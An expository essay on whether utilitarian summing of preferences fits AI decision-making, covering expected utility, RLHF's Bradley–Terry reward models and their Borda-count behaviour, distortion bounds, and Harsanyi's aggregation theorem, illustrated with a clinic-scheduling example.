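# Whether adding up utilities is an adequate model of human preferences for AI decisions

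## What it means to add up people's preferences

Utilitarian aggregation is a method for making one decision on behalf of many people. The decision-maker gives each option a number for each person, higher if the person prefers it more, then adds the numbers across people and chooses the option with the largest total. Jeremy Bentham reasoned this way in the eighteenth century using units of pleasure, and economists later based the numbers on preferences instead. The method matters for artificial intelligence because a chatbot, a recommender system or a clinic's scheduling software serves many people who want different things, and its builders have to decide whose wishes prevail. Critics argue that AI researchers add up preferences too readily, and that what people choose or say makes sense only in light of the circumstances that produced it. Judging that complaint requires some understanding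 of what the numbers represent.

### From preferences to numbers

To prefer one option is to rank it above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to a person, which distinguishes it from the claim that one option simply is better than another. It also involves at least two options, so "this clinic is good" does not yet express a preference. The concept is deliberately minimal, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls it "thin". People use the word for a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour, but in each case the ranking does not include the person's reasons.

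A utility function turns one person's ranking into scores, such that

$$u(X) > u(Y) \text{ exactly when the person prefers } X \text{ to } Y.$$

A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if her ranking of options is complete (given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z). People may not meet either condition. Many could not say whether the destruction of the Giza pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for incompleteness. The usual argument for transitivity features a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she prefers. A dealer could keep trading her the same three stamps until she ran out of money. Circular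 preferences may therefore be irrational, but people could still have them.

Scores that only reproduce a ranking don't show how strong the preferences are. Suppose a patient would rather save 101 minutes on a clinic visit than 51, and would rather save 51 than 1. The scores 3, 2, 1 reproduce her ranking, and so do 1000, 2, 1. Adding such scores across patients would be arbitrary, because the total would depend on which set the analyst chose. In the 1900s, the economist Vilfredo Pareto concluded that social scientists should use only rankings, because nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure.

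Gambles offered a way to measure the strength of people's preferences again. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that a person's choices under uncertainty reveal more about their utility function than just the order in which it ranks outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

Their procedure works like this for the patient. Give her worst outcome, 1 minute saved, a utility of 0, and her best, 101 minutes, a utility of 1. Then offer her a choice between 51 minutes for certain and a gamble that yields 101 minutes with probability *p* and 1 minute otherwise. If *p* is 0.99 she takes the gamble, and if it is 0.10 she takes the certain 51. Somewhere in between lies a probability at which she does not care; say it is 0.7. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities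 of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i).$$

Since she is indifferent, the certain 51 minutes has the same utility as the gamble, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. These utilities measure more than the order of her preferences. Going from 1 minute to 51 adds 0.7, and going from 51 to 101 adds only 0.3, so the first fifty extra minutes are worth more than twice as much to her as the next fifty, at least as measured by the risks she would take for them.

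Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if an outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as attractive. Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

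The procedure doesn't fix the zero point or the unit. Utilities of 20, 90 and 120 describe the patient exactly as well as 0, 0.7 and 1, much as Fahrenheit describes the weather as well as Celsius. The choice of scale is harmless for one person, but it matters when adding up the utilities of two people. Multiplying one patient's utilities by a hundred doesn't change which gambles she accepts, but it makes her influence on any total a hundred times greater.

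### The sum, and a scheduler with three plans

Write $U_i(x)$ for person *i*'s utility from option *x*. The utilitarian sum is then

$$W(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x),$$

and the rule is to choose the option with the largest *W*. The weights are fixed numbers that do not vary with the option; the unweighted version sets them all to 1. The economist John Harsanyi derived this form from a short list of conditions on rational choice, but many people who use it have no theorem in mind. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, write that summing can look like the "obvious, theory-neutral" approach, and they point to one reason for its appeal. Someone facing uncertainty multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds. The utilitarian sum has the same shape, with the size of each group where the probability used to be.

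Moore and colleagues asked participants to pick the best compromise among health-department proposals that would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. In a variant of their set-up, an AI system schedules clinic appointments for three equally large groups of patients and must adopt one of three plans. The table gives the minutes that each patient in a group would save per visit. The numbers for plans A and B come from one of the study's scenarios, where they were dollars off the cost of a visit. Plan C is not from the study.

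| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 |
| B | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 |
| C | 45 | 90 | 60 | 195 |

If we treat minutes as utilities for now, a scheduler that follows the utilitarian sum adopts plan A, with 203 against 195 for C and 153 for B. The groups are equal in size, so their weights make no difference. Plan A gives Group 1 only one minute, but the sum doesn't reflect that inequality, because moving a minute from one group to another leaves the total unchanged, however little either group has. Somebody who dislikes plan A might want another formula (multiplying the three numbers favours C, and looking only at the worst-off group favours B), or might doubt that any formula applied to these numbers could settle which plan to choose.

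Another, less obvious reply is that a person can reject plan A and keep addition by disputing the numbers being added. Treating minutes as utilities assumes that every patient would be indifferent between 51 minutes for certain and an even chance of 1 or 101. Suppose instead that everyone had the same utilities as the patient described earlier, 0, 0.7 and 1, and that those scales were comparable between people. Plan A would then total 2 and plan B 2.1, so addition would favour plan B.

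### Which preferences go into the sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference, which can differ from one another. An elicited preference is whatever some procedure records, such as a survey answer, a click, or an annotator's choice between two chatbot replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots, uses annotators' choices as data. A welfare preference concerns only what is good for the person who has it. An all-things-considered preference is a judgement about what is better overall, including for moral and social reasons.

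Their example is a survey on whether users would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. If the developer cares about the users' immediate welfare, counting each answer equally seems adequate. But the same users may also think that copying authors' work is unlawful or unfair, and that on balance the model should not do it. The survey does not measure those views. A developer who adds up the answers and claims that the public favours such a model has mistaken what users would enjoy for what they think the model should do, and surveying more people would not correct the mistake.

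The gap is wider when annotators label replies as harmful or toxic, because such a label assesses a reply on only one criterion. It measures neither the annotator's own welfare nor their overall judgment of the reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their labels, with each counted equally, will almost certainly cause harm.

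The same ambiguity arises for the scheduler. A patient in group 2 saves 101 minutes under plan A and 51 under plan B, so her welfare preference is for A. She may still think B is fairer and prefer it all things considered. If the clinic's form asks only "Which plan would you like?", she could answer with either preference. Rewriting the form to ask for all-things-considered preferences and then summing those would not be enough, because the total would count group 1's interests once through group 1's own answers and again through group 2's sympathy. The weight given to group 1's interests would then depend on how sympathetic group 2 is. This is one reason why the sum fits welfare preferences best.

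### A moral theory and a modelling convenience

Preference utilitarianism is a theory of what makes actions right. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* lists four elements that every utilitarian theory shares: consequentialism (one ought always to promote overall value), welfarism (the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of individuals), impartiality, and aggregationism (the well-being of different individuals adds up). In the preference version, well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences. Few philosophers think this is true of every preference a person has, and defenders usually refine the 

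view, for instance by counting only informed preferences.

An engineer can add up utilities without believing any of this. Optimisation software needs a single quantity to maximise, total minutes saved is easy to compute, and the clinic may treat the result as a suggestion that its staff can overrule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish an aggregation procedure, which is part of a decision system, from a standard of rightness, which determines what the system ought to achieve. Someone can accept adding as one and reject it as the other. A utilitarian with poor data might guarantee every group a minimum because they expect this to produce more welfare in the long run. A manager who believes in patients' rights might let the software sum minutes because the timetable doesn't affect those rights.

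In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas suspects that preference-based utilitarianism is close to a default position among leading figures in AI. He grants that many who take this approach have never heard of utilitarianism or would reject it, and he takes their disavowals as a sign of its strong influence. That inference is hasty, because a researcher who rejects the theory but still adds up preferences may be influenced by it, or may have picked a convenient objective for a task where the choice matters little.

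### The criticism, and three senses of "adequate"

Critics of adding up preferences make two claims. The first is that AI research assumes this model by treating values as preferences, preferences as scores, and good behaviour by an AI system as whatever maximises the total. The second is that nobody can interpret a person's preferences correctly without considering the conditions in which she formed or expressed them, such as the wording of the question, the options on offer, her role at the time, the norms around her, and any deprivation or past influence. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make both claims in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They annotated 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and concluded that most let preferences stand in for values and rely on some form of utility maximisation. They object that people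 construct their values in specific social and cultural contexts.

Tasioulas strengthens the second complaint by arguing that preferences may carry prejudice, rest on false information, or be psychological adaptations to oppressive circumstances. Suppose the patients in group 1 have had to sit in waiting rooms for hours all their lives, and tell the clinic that they do not much mind. If the clinic accepts this, it will assign low utilities to the time they would save, and the sum will favour plan A even more. Any mistake would be in the utilities the clinic assigned rather than in the addition.

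One can therefore accept either part of the criticism without the other. A utilitarian might agree that group 1's answers need correcting because its members have waited in queues all their lives, and then add up the corrected answers. A critic of addition might accept every stated preference as given and still deny that large gains for two groups outweigh the neglect of a third.

Whether adding up utilities is adequate also depends on what it is used for. If it is used to describe people's preferences, the question is whether a utility function can capture how people value things. If a system uses it to learn those preferences, by fitting utility functions to choices and answers, the test is whether the system ends up with a usable estimate of what people care about. It could also be used as a standard of action, under which an AI system ought to do whatever has the highest total utility.

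An argument against one of these need not apply to the others. The person who cannot rank the pyramids against the panda is evidence against the description, but a learning method might still work, because a false model of choice can predict well enough for a narrow task. Many AI methods assume that people choose the option with higher utility more often than not and err only at random, although psychologists have long known that the errors are systematic.

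Utilities are also hard to infer from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that ranks apples above oranges explains the purchases, but so does a degenerate one that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from the purchases which function is correct. Even if a system somehow knew everyone's utilities, whether it should maximise their sum would remain an open question.

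Tasioulas objects to that last step. He asks: if satisfying preferences is all that counts, why not feed a few Christians to the lions whenever enough Roman spectators would enjoy it? The objection would stand even with perfect measurements of every preference in the arena.

The standard depends partly on the description, though. If people had no preferences stable enough to score, or if no one could compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's, there would be no definite total to maximise.

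## Whether AI research assumes a utilitarian sum

The critics' first claim, about what AI research assumes, combines three assumptions: that preferences can stand in for values, that an AI system should maximise a score, and that the score should be a sum across people. A researcher can make one of these assumptions without the others. An assistant that serves a single user can maximise a score without summing across people, and a clinic scheduler that multiplied the three groups' minutes would maximise a score for many people without adding their minutes together.

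### What reviewers of the field found

Smart and colleagues chose their 94 papers by starting from four heavily cited papers on RLHF and collecting 576 papers published from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and excluded those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two of the reviewers read each remaining paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

The results support much of the complaint. About 79% of the papers contain no definition or description of values. Preferences serve as a proxy for values in 82%, compared with 9% that start from principles, and 87% rely on some form of utility maximisation. In total, 91% do not indicate which group of people should supply the values. Ouyang and colleagues were franker than most about the version of GPT-3 they trained with RLHF, writing that it reflected the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly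 our labelers and researchers".

The 87% figure is less striking given that papers citing work on RLHF will often use RLHF, which maximises a score by construction, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers also disagreed about individual papers. Their answers on utility maximisation matched 84% of the time, but when most papers fall into one category, many matches occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 when reviewers always agree, was only 0.37.

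More importantly, none of the thirteen questions is about how a paper combines different people's preferences. In an abstract on Google Research's website, Smart and colleagues write that value alignment is often "reduced to an exercise in utility maximization". That phrase need not mean utilitarianism, since it would also fit a machine that maximised one person's utility at everybody else's expense.

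Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do address the combining of preferences. They describe a "preferentist" approach to alignment, made up of four theses:

- People's behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
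- A system aligned with one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- A system aligned with several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

They present these as a cluster of views and argue that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. They base this on a reading of the main methods and give no count of papers. Only the thesis about several people concerns aggregation, and "aggregate" there need not mean a sum, since it could also mean a vote or a product of utilities.

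The claim about addition comes from Moore and colleagues, who write that researchers in AI and other fields have used the utilitarian sum, "often unreflectively". They support the claim about AI with four citations. So the critics have good evidence that alignment researchers work with preferences and maximise scores, but rather little evidence that they sum utilities across people. A better test is what the standard training method computes.

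### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual RLHF procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A developer gives a language model a prompt, draws two replies, and asks an annotator which is better. The annotator does not score the replies or report how much better the preferred one is.

The developer then fits a reward model, a scoring program that gives each reply a single number *r*. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

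$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two replies have equal rewards, each is chosen half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is chosen 95% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

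The training data normally list the prompt, the two replies and the preferred reply, but not who chose it. Everyone's labels are pooled, and each reply gets a single reward. Smart and colleagues found that, in papers that reported the number of labelers, there were usually fewer than a hundred.

Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with:

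$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot's distribution over replies, $\pi_0$ is the starting model's, KL measures how far apart the two are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but gives the same result under idealised conditions.

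This procedure never adds one person's utility to another's. The Bradley–Terry formula models a single judge whose choices are partly random. If all the annotators shared one utility function and their choices varied as the formula assumes, the fitted rewards would recover that function. When annotators want different things, the fit treats their disagreement as noise around a common opinion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user.

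### Counting heads and adding strengths

Suppose a hundred annotators compare replies X and Y. Sixty prefer X by 0.1 and forty prefer Y by 1.0, on scales we assume are comparable between people. X gains 60 × 0.1 = 6 and Y gains 40 × 1.0 = 40, so a utilitarian picks Y. But if every annotator chooses the reply they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores X higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the chatbot towards X.

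This result depends on how consistently people choose. If the annotators' choices vary as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for these utilities, the sixty choose X only 52% of the time, while the forty choose Y 73% of the time. X then wins 42% of all comparisons, and the reward model favours Y after all, because how consistently people choose partly reflects how much they care. X wins again only if annotators are far more consistent, as if we had multiplied all their utilities by more than about 16.

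How often people waver between two replies only partly reveals how strongly they prefer one, because nobody can choose a reply more than 100% of the time. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example in which 70% of users prefer an option by 1 and the other 30% oppose it by a larger amount *M*. RLHF favours the option however large *M* becomes, because once the opponents reject it practically every time, caring more does not change their labels.

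Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly, but students who need the grant may never hear about it.

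A student's family income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that when context is hidden, the fitted rewards rank replies by Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. In RLHF, a reply's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly drawn rival.

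The proof is short. At the best fit, the share of comparisons that the model predicts for each reply *y* must equal the share that the reply actually wins:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big],$$

where *z* is a random rival. If the prediction were too low, raising $r(y)$ would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering $r(y)$ would. The right-hand side always rises with $r(y)$, and the set of rivals is the same for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The argument assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply its own score.

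Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the Borda ranking normally matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every reply and are independent across replies. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because people disagree about it far more than about most advice. In general, if people always pick what they prefer, no method can recover average utility from their comparisons, however many there are.

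The hidden context may also be the question the annotator was answering. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. When they instead estimated a range of possible scores for each reply and judged the reply by the low end, the rate fell to 13% in their best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. This experiment pooled conflicting criteria, which works the same way as pooling the preferences of people who disagree.

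### When a third option changes the winner

A second example shows the difference between Borda count and addition more clearly. Sixty annotators rank three replies X, Y, Z, and forty rank them Y, Z, X.

| Reply | Rank among the 60 | Rank among the 40 | Borda points | Points without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 3rd | 120 | 60 |
| Y | 2nd | 1st | 140 | 40 |
| Z | 3rd | 2nd | 40 | – |

Y wins with 140 points. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z. Without Z, X wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Including Z adds more points to Y than to X because all hundred annotators prefer Y to Z, while only sixty prefer X to Z.

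Under a utilitarian sum, removing Z cannot change the ranking of X and Y, because their totals depend only on how much people value X and Y. RLHF is open to such changes in practice because language models tend to produce many variants of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one reply can change the rewards of the others, so the outcome may depend on how many paraphrases are in the sample. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that have many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide which replies count as close.

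Small changes in labelling also lead to different voting rules. Many developers take a majority vote among annotators before fitting the reward model, and discard the margin. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40, so it would win under Copeland even with Z present. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) note in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. RLHF therefore computes a Borda count only under certain conditions.

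Dong and colleagues also examine cases that no reward model can fit. Suppose that X beats Y two-thirds of the time, Y beats Z two-thirds of the time, and Z beats X two-thirds of the time. This can happen even if each annotator's own ranking is consistent. To match these results, X's reward would have to exceed Y's, Y's exceed Z's, and Z's exceed X's, each by ln 2, or 0.69. X's reward would then have to be 2.08 higher than itself, which is impossible. There can be more of these loops when a reward model distinguishes replies more finely, so a more detailed model does not always fit better.

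Reward models depart most sharply from adding utilities when they contradict a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model restricted to a linear function of a reply's features can give the lower reward to a reply that every annotator prefers. The model has to use the same few parameters for all comparisons, so it may rank the unanimous pair wrongly in order to fit the others. A sum of the annotators' utilities with positive weights would always rank the unanimously preferred reply higher, so a procedure that can do otherwise is hard to call utilitarian.

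These choices often go unnoticed. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives act as voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral. Leike and colleagues (2018, quoted in Smart and colleagues) described reward modelling as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided it gets enough feedback. The Borda result makes that claim hard to defend for a population whose members disagree.

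### How far the result can fall below the best total

A utilitarian might not mind a vote count if it usually led to nearly the same total. Gölz and colleagues worked out how bad the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 4 means that for some population the method achieves only a quarter of the utility that was possible. Each user's utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a user is assumed to pick *a* over *b* with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$. A higher $\beta$ means users pick the option they value more with greater consistency. With $\beta = 5$, a user picks the option she prefers 73% of the time if its utility is 0.2 higher, and 99% of the time if its utility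 is 1 higher.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options, which comes to about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority gets a sliver of utility from every option except that one. With the right group sizes, every comparison is a coin flip on average. The special option is worth 2.5 times as much as any other to the population as a whole, but the data contain no sign of which option it is.

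RLHF does worse than this floor. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, its worst case at $\beta = 5$ is above 2.5 and at most about 6.4, the square of the floor. These bounds also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank chatbots by fitting the same formula to users' votes.

With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. Suppose annotators mostly compare replies *a* and *b* with a popular reply *c*, and hardly ever with each other. A tiny group that loves *b* can give it slightly more wins against *c* than *a* gets, although nearly everyone else values *a* more than *b*. The reward model then ranks *b* above *a*. If the starting model almost never produces *c*, and the penalty keeps *c* rare, training favors *b* over *a*. If developers also pair replies in a correlated way, the distortion can exceed any limit that depends on $\beta$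 alone.

These are all worst cases. The exponential loss requires annotators to compare a different mix of replies from the one the starting model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the two match. They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion that comparisons allow. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a chatbot whose replies win at least half of their comparisons against those of any permitted rival. So a utilitarian who has only pooled comparisons and wants to guard against the worst case has a reason not to rely on a single score.

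### Methods that aim at the sum

Some researchers treat the gap between RLHF and average utility as a flaw to fix. Aouad and colleagues say their goal is the population's average utility, and cite Harsanyi's theorem in support. They show that, when differences between replies follow a normal distribution, RLHF in effect computes a weighted average of users' preferences that gives less weight to people who choose more predictably. Users with the strongest preferences therefore have the least influence relative to the strength of their preferences.

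Ordinary training penalises a reward model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator checks only whether the model ranked the two replies in the same order as the annotator. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that those who like a reply unusually much balance those who like it unusually little. Under that assumption, the reply that wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility.

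Symmetry is a strong assumption in the cases that worry critics. In the example where 70% mildly favour an option and 30% hate it, about 51% of the labels support the option. With only two options, the sign estimator follows the majority of labels, as RLHF does, so it would choose the same wrong answer. The estimator corrects a bias in how a reward model fits many comparisons, but it cannot detect a strongly opposed minority that is not visible in the labels.

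Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each simulated person would be to prefer one reply over the other in 43,834 pairs, then fitted a utility function to each person. They treated the average of those functions as the population's true preferences. Standard RLHF ranked about 12% of pairs differently from this average, and the sign estimator 8%, even though the population did not meet the symmetry condition. The angle between the estimated and true preferences, which is zero for a perfect estimate, was 63 degrees with standard RLHF and 41 degrees with the sign estimator.

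The 12% suggests that ordinary RLHF may track average utility fairly well when people broadly agree. The simulated people did broadly agree, since two of them chosen at random differed by an average of 10 percentage points in their probability of preferring a given reply. When Aouad and colleagues artificially increased the disagreement, the sign estimator's advantage grew. Neither figure is much evidence about topics on which real people are deeply divided.

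Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take a more direct route and estimate each person's preferences separately. They assume that utility is linear in some set of features. For a clinic scheduler, these might include the minutes a patient saves and the distance she travels. If $\theta_n$ lists how much person *n* values each feature, and $\psi$ lists how much of each feature the system delivers on average compared with choosing at random, then that person's gain is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, and the weighted total is

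$$\sum_n w_n\,(\theta_n \cdot \psi) = \Big(\sum_n w_n\theta_n\Big)\cdot \psi.$$

Each possible $\psi$ is a point in what Wojtowicz and colleagues call impact space. Because the total is linear in $\psi$, finding the best system becomes a standard optimisation problem, and the designer can add limits on how much any person or group may lose. They apply the method to people's preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot replies and trolley problems.

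This is closer to a utilitarian sum than anything in ordinary RLHF, but the sum requires much more information. A developer has to know which preferences belong to whom, choose the weights $w_n$, and assume that a unit of utility means the same for each person. Anonymous labels don't provide any of this. Capping individual losses also departs from pure utilitarianism, since the cap can rule out the option with the largest total.

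### How much of the charge holds

Some theorists do adopt the sum. Aouad et al. and Wojtowicz et al. use it as their objective and defend it with Harsanyi's theorem, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also argues for adding up preferences. Gölz et al. measure methods by average utility, but they call a high average a "minimal requirement", which leaves room for other standards. But the charge that AI research assumes a utilitarian sum is wrong about common training practice, at least if "utilitarian" has its usual meaning.

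RLHF still shares some of the features that critics dislike about addition. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda count is itself an average over people, in which each annotator contributes the reply's percentile in her own ranking instead of its utility to her. Small gains for many people can therefore still outweigh a large loss for a few, and more easily than in a utilitarian sum, because a percentile does not grow with the size of the loss. However, a few people with extreme preferences cannot dominate the result as they could dominate a sum.

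A utilitarian sum would have served the low-income students in the Pell Grant example better. Telling students about the grant has the higher total utility because the grant matters so much to them and the inconvenience to everyone else is so slight. The company overlooked their interests because it counted clicks from mostly well-off customers without considering who was responding or what they stood to lose.

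## The case for adding up

A larger total is attractive in the Pell Grant example, but a utilitarian wants the largest total in every case, including ones like plan A, where one group of patients gets almost nothing. For most of utilitarianism's history, its defenders offered no argument for this. Jeremy Bentham said to sum up the good and bad tendencies of an act across individuals but gave no reason for summing in particular, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955.

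### Three premises

Harsanyi imagined a planner who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and everyone in the group accepts the same probabilities. He made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.
- The planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
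- The planner respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

Economists know the third premise as the Pareto principle. From these premises it follows that the planner ranks every lottery *L* by

$$W(L) = a_1U_1(L) + a_2U_2(L) + \dots + a_nU_n(L) + b,$$

where $U_i$ is person *i*'s von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the weights $a_i$ are positive, and *b* is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

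None of the three assumptions involves adding utilities or comparing one person's gain with another's. Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin and Pivato, 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*). Most people who dislike the conclusion would have accepted all three assumptions if they had read those first.

### Where the addition comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove a two-person version using fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is *a* and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*, both between 0 and 1. The planner's utility, *V*(Ann's fruit, Bob's fruit), runs from 0 when both get coconuts to 1 when both get bananas. The task is to find *V*(apple, strawberry).

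Consider two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in either flip, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither of them minds which flip the planner uses. By unanimity, the planner doesn't mind either. Since the planner values a lottery at its expected utility,

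$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac12 V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

The halves cancel, which leaves one term for Ann's apple and another for Bob's strawberry.

Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, he is indifferent too, so the planner must be. Hence *V*(apple, coconut) equals *a* times *V*(banana, coconut). The same reasoning for Bob gives *s* times *V*(coconut, banana). Calling those two constants $w_A$ and $w_B$,

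$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = w_A\,a + w_B\,s.$$

Unanimity allows the planner to replace a situation in which two people receive things together with a lottery in which they receive them separately. The planner then adds up their utilities because a lottery's expected utility is a sum over its outcomes.

The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption but did not state it until 1992. Later proofs do not need it, but without it more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking.

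### A coin flip that both people want

The theorem implies that a planner who does not maximise a weighted sum must violate one of the premises. For example, a planner might have to choose between giving two people a utility of 4 each and flipping a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 0.

| Option | Final utilities | Each person's expected utility | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
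| Coin flip | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | (4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Both people prefer the flip, because 5 is more than 4. A planner who applies maximin to the final utilities picks the sure thing, because maximin favours the option whose worst-off person is best off. A planner who uses the Nash product, which multiplies the two final utilities, also picks the sure thing. Both planners overrule the two people they serve, while a planner who adds the utilities picks the flip, as both people want.

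A supporter of maximin could instead apply the rule to expected utilities, before the coin lands. The flip then scores 5 and (4, 4) scores 4, so the planner prefers the flip, as everyone else does. But the planner's own rankings are then inconsistent. They violate the independence axiom, because the planner ranks (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10), yet ranks an even chance of those two above (4, 4). If the planner could still change the outcome after the coin landed, maximin would require switching to (4, 4) either way. People who foresaw this would know that the flip they both wanted was not really available.

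The clinic's three plans illustrate the same point. Suppose the scheduler drew lots to decide which group saves one minute under plan A and which two save 101. Each patient would expect to save about 68 minutes, compared with 51 under plan B. If minutes are utilities, every patient would prefer the draw, but a scheduler that follows maximin or multiplies the groups' minutes would choose plan B.

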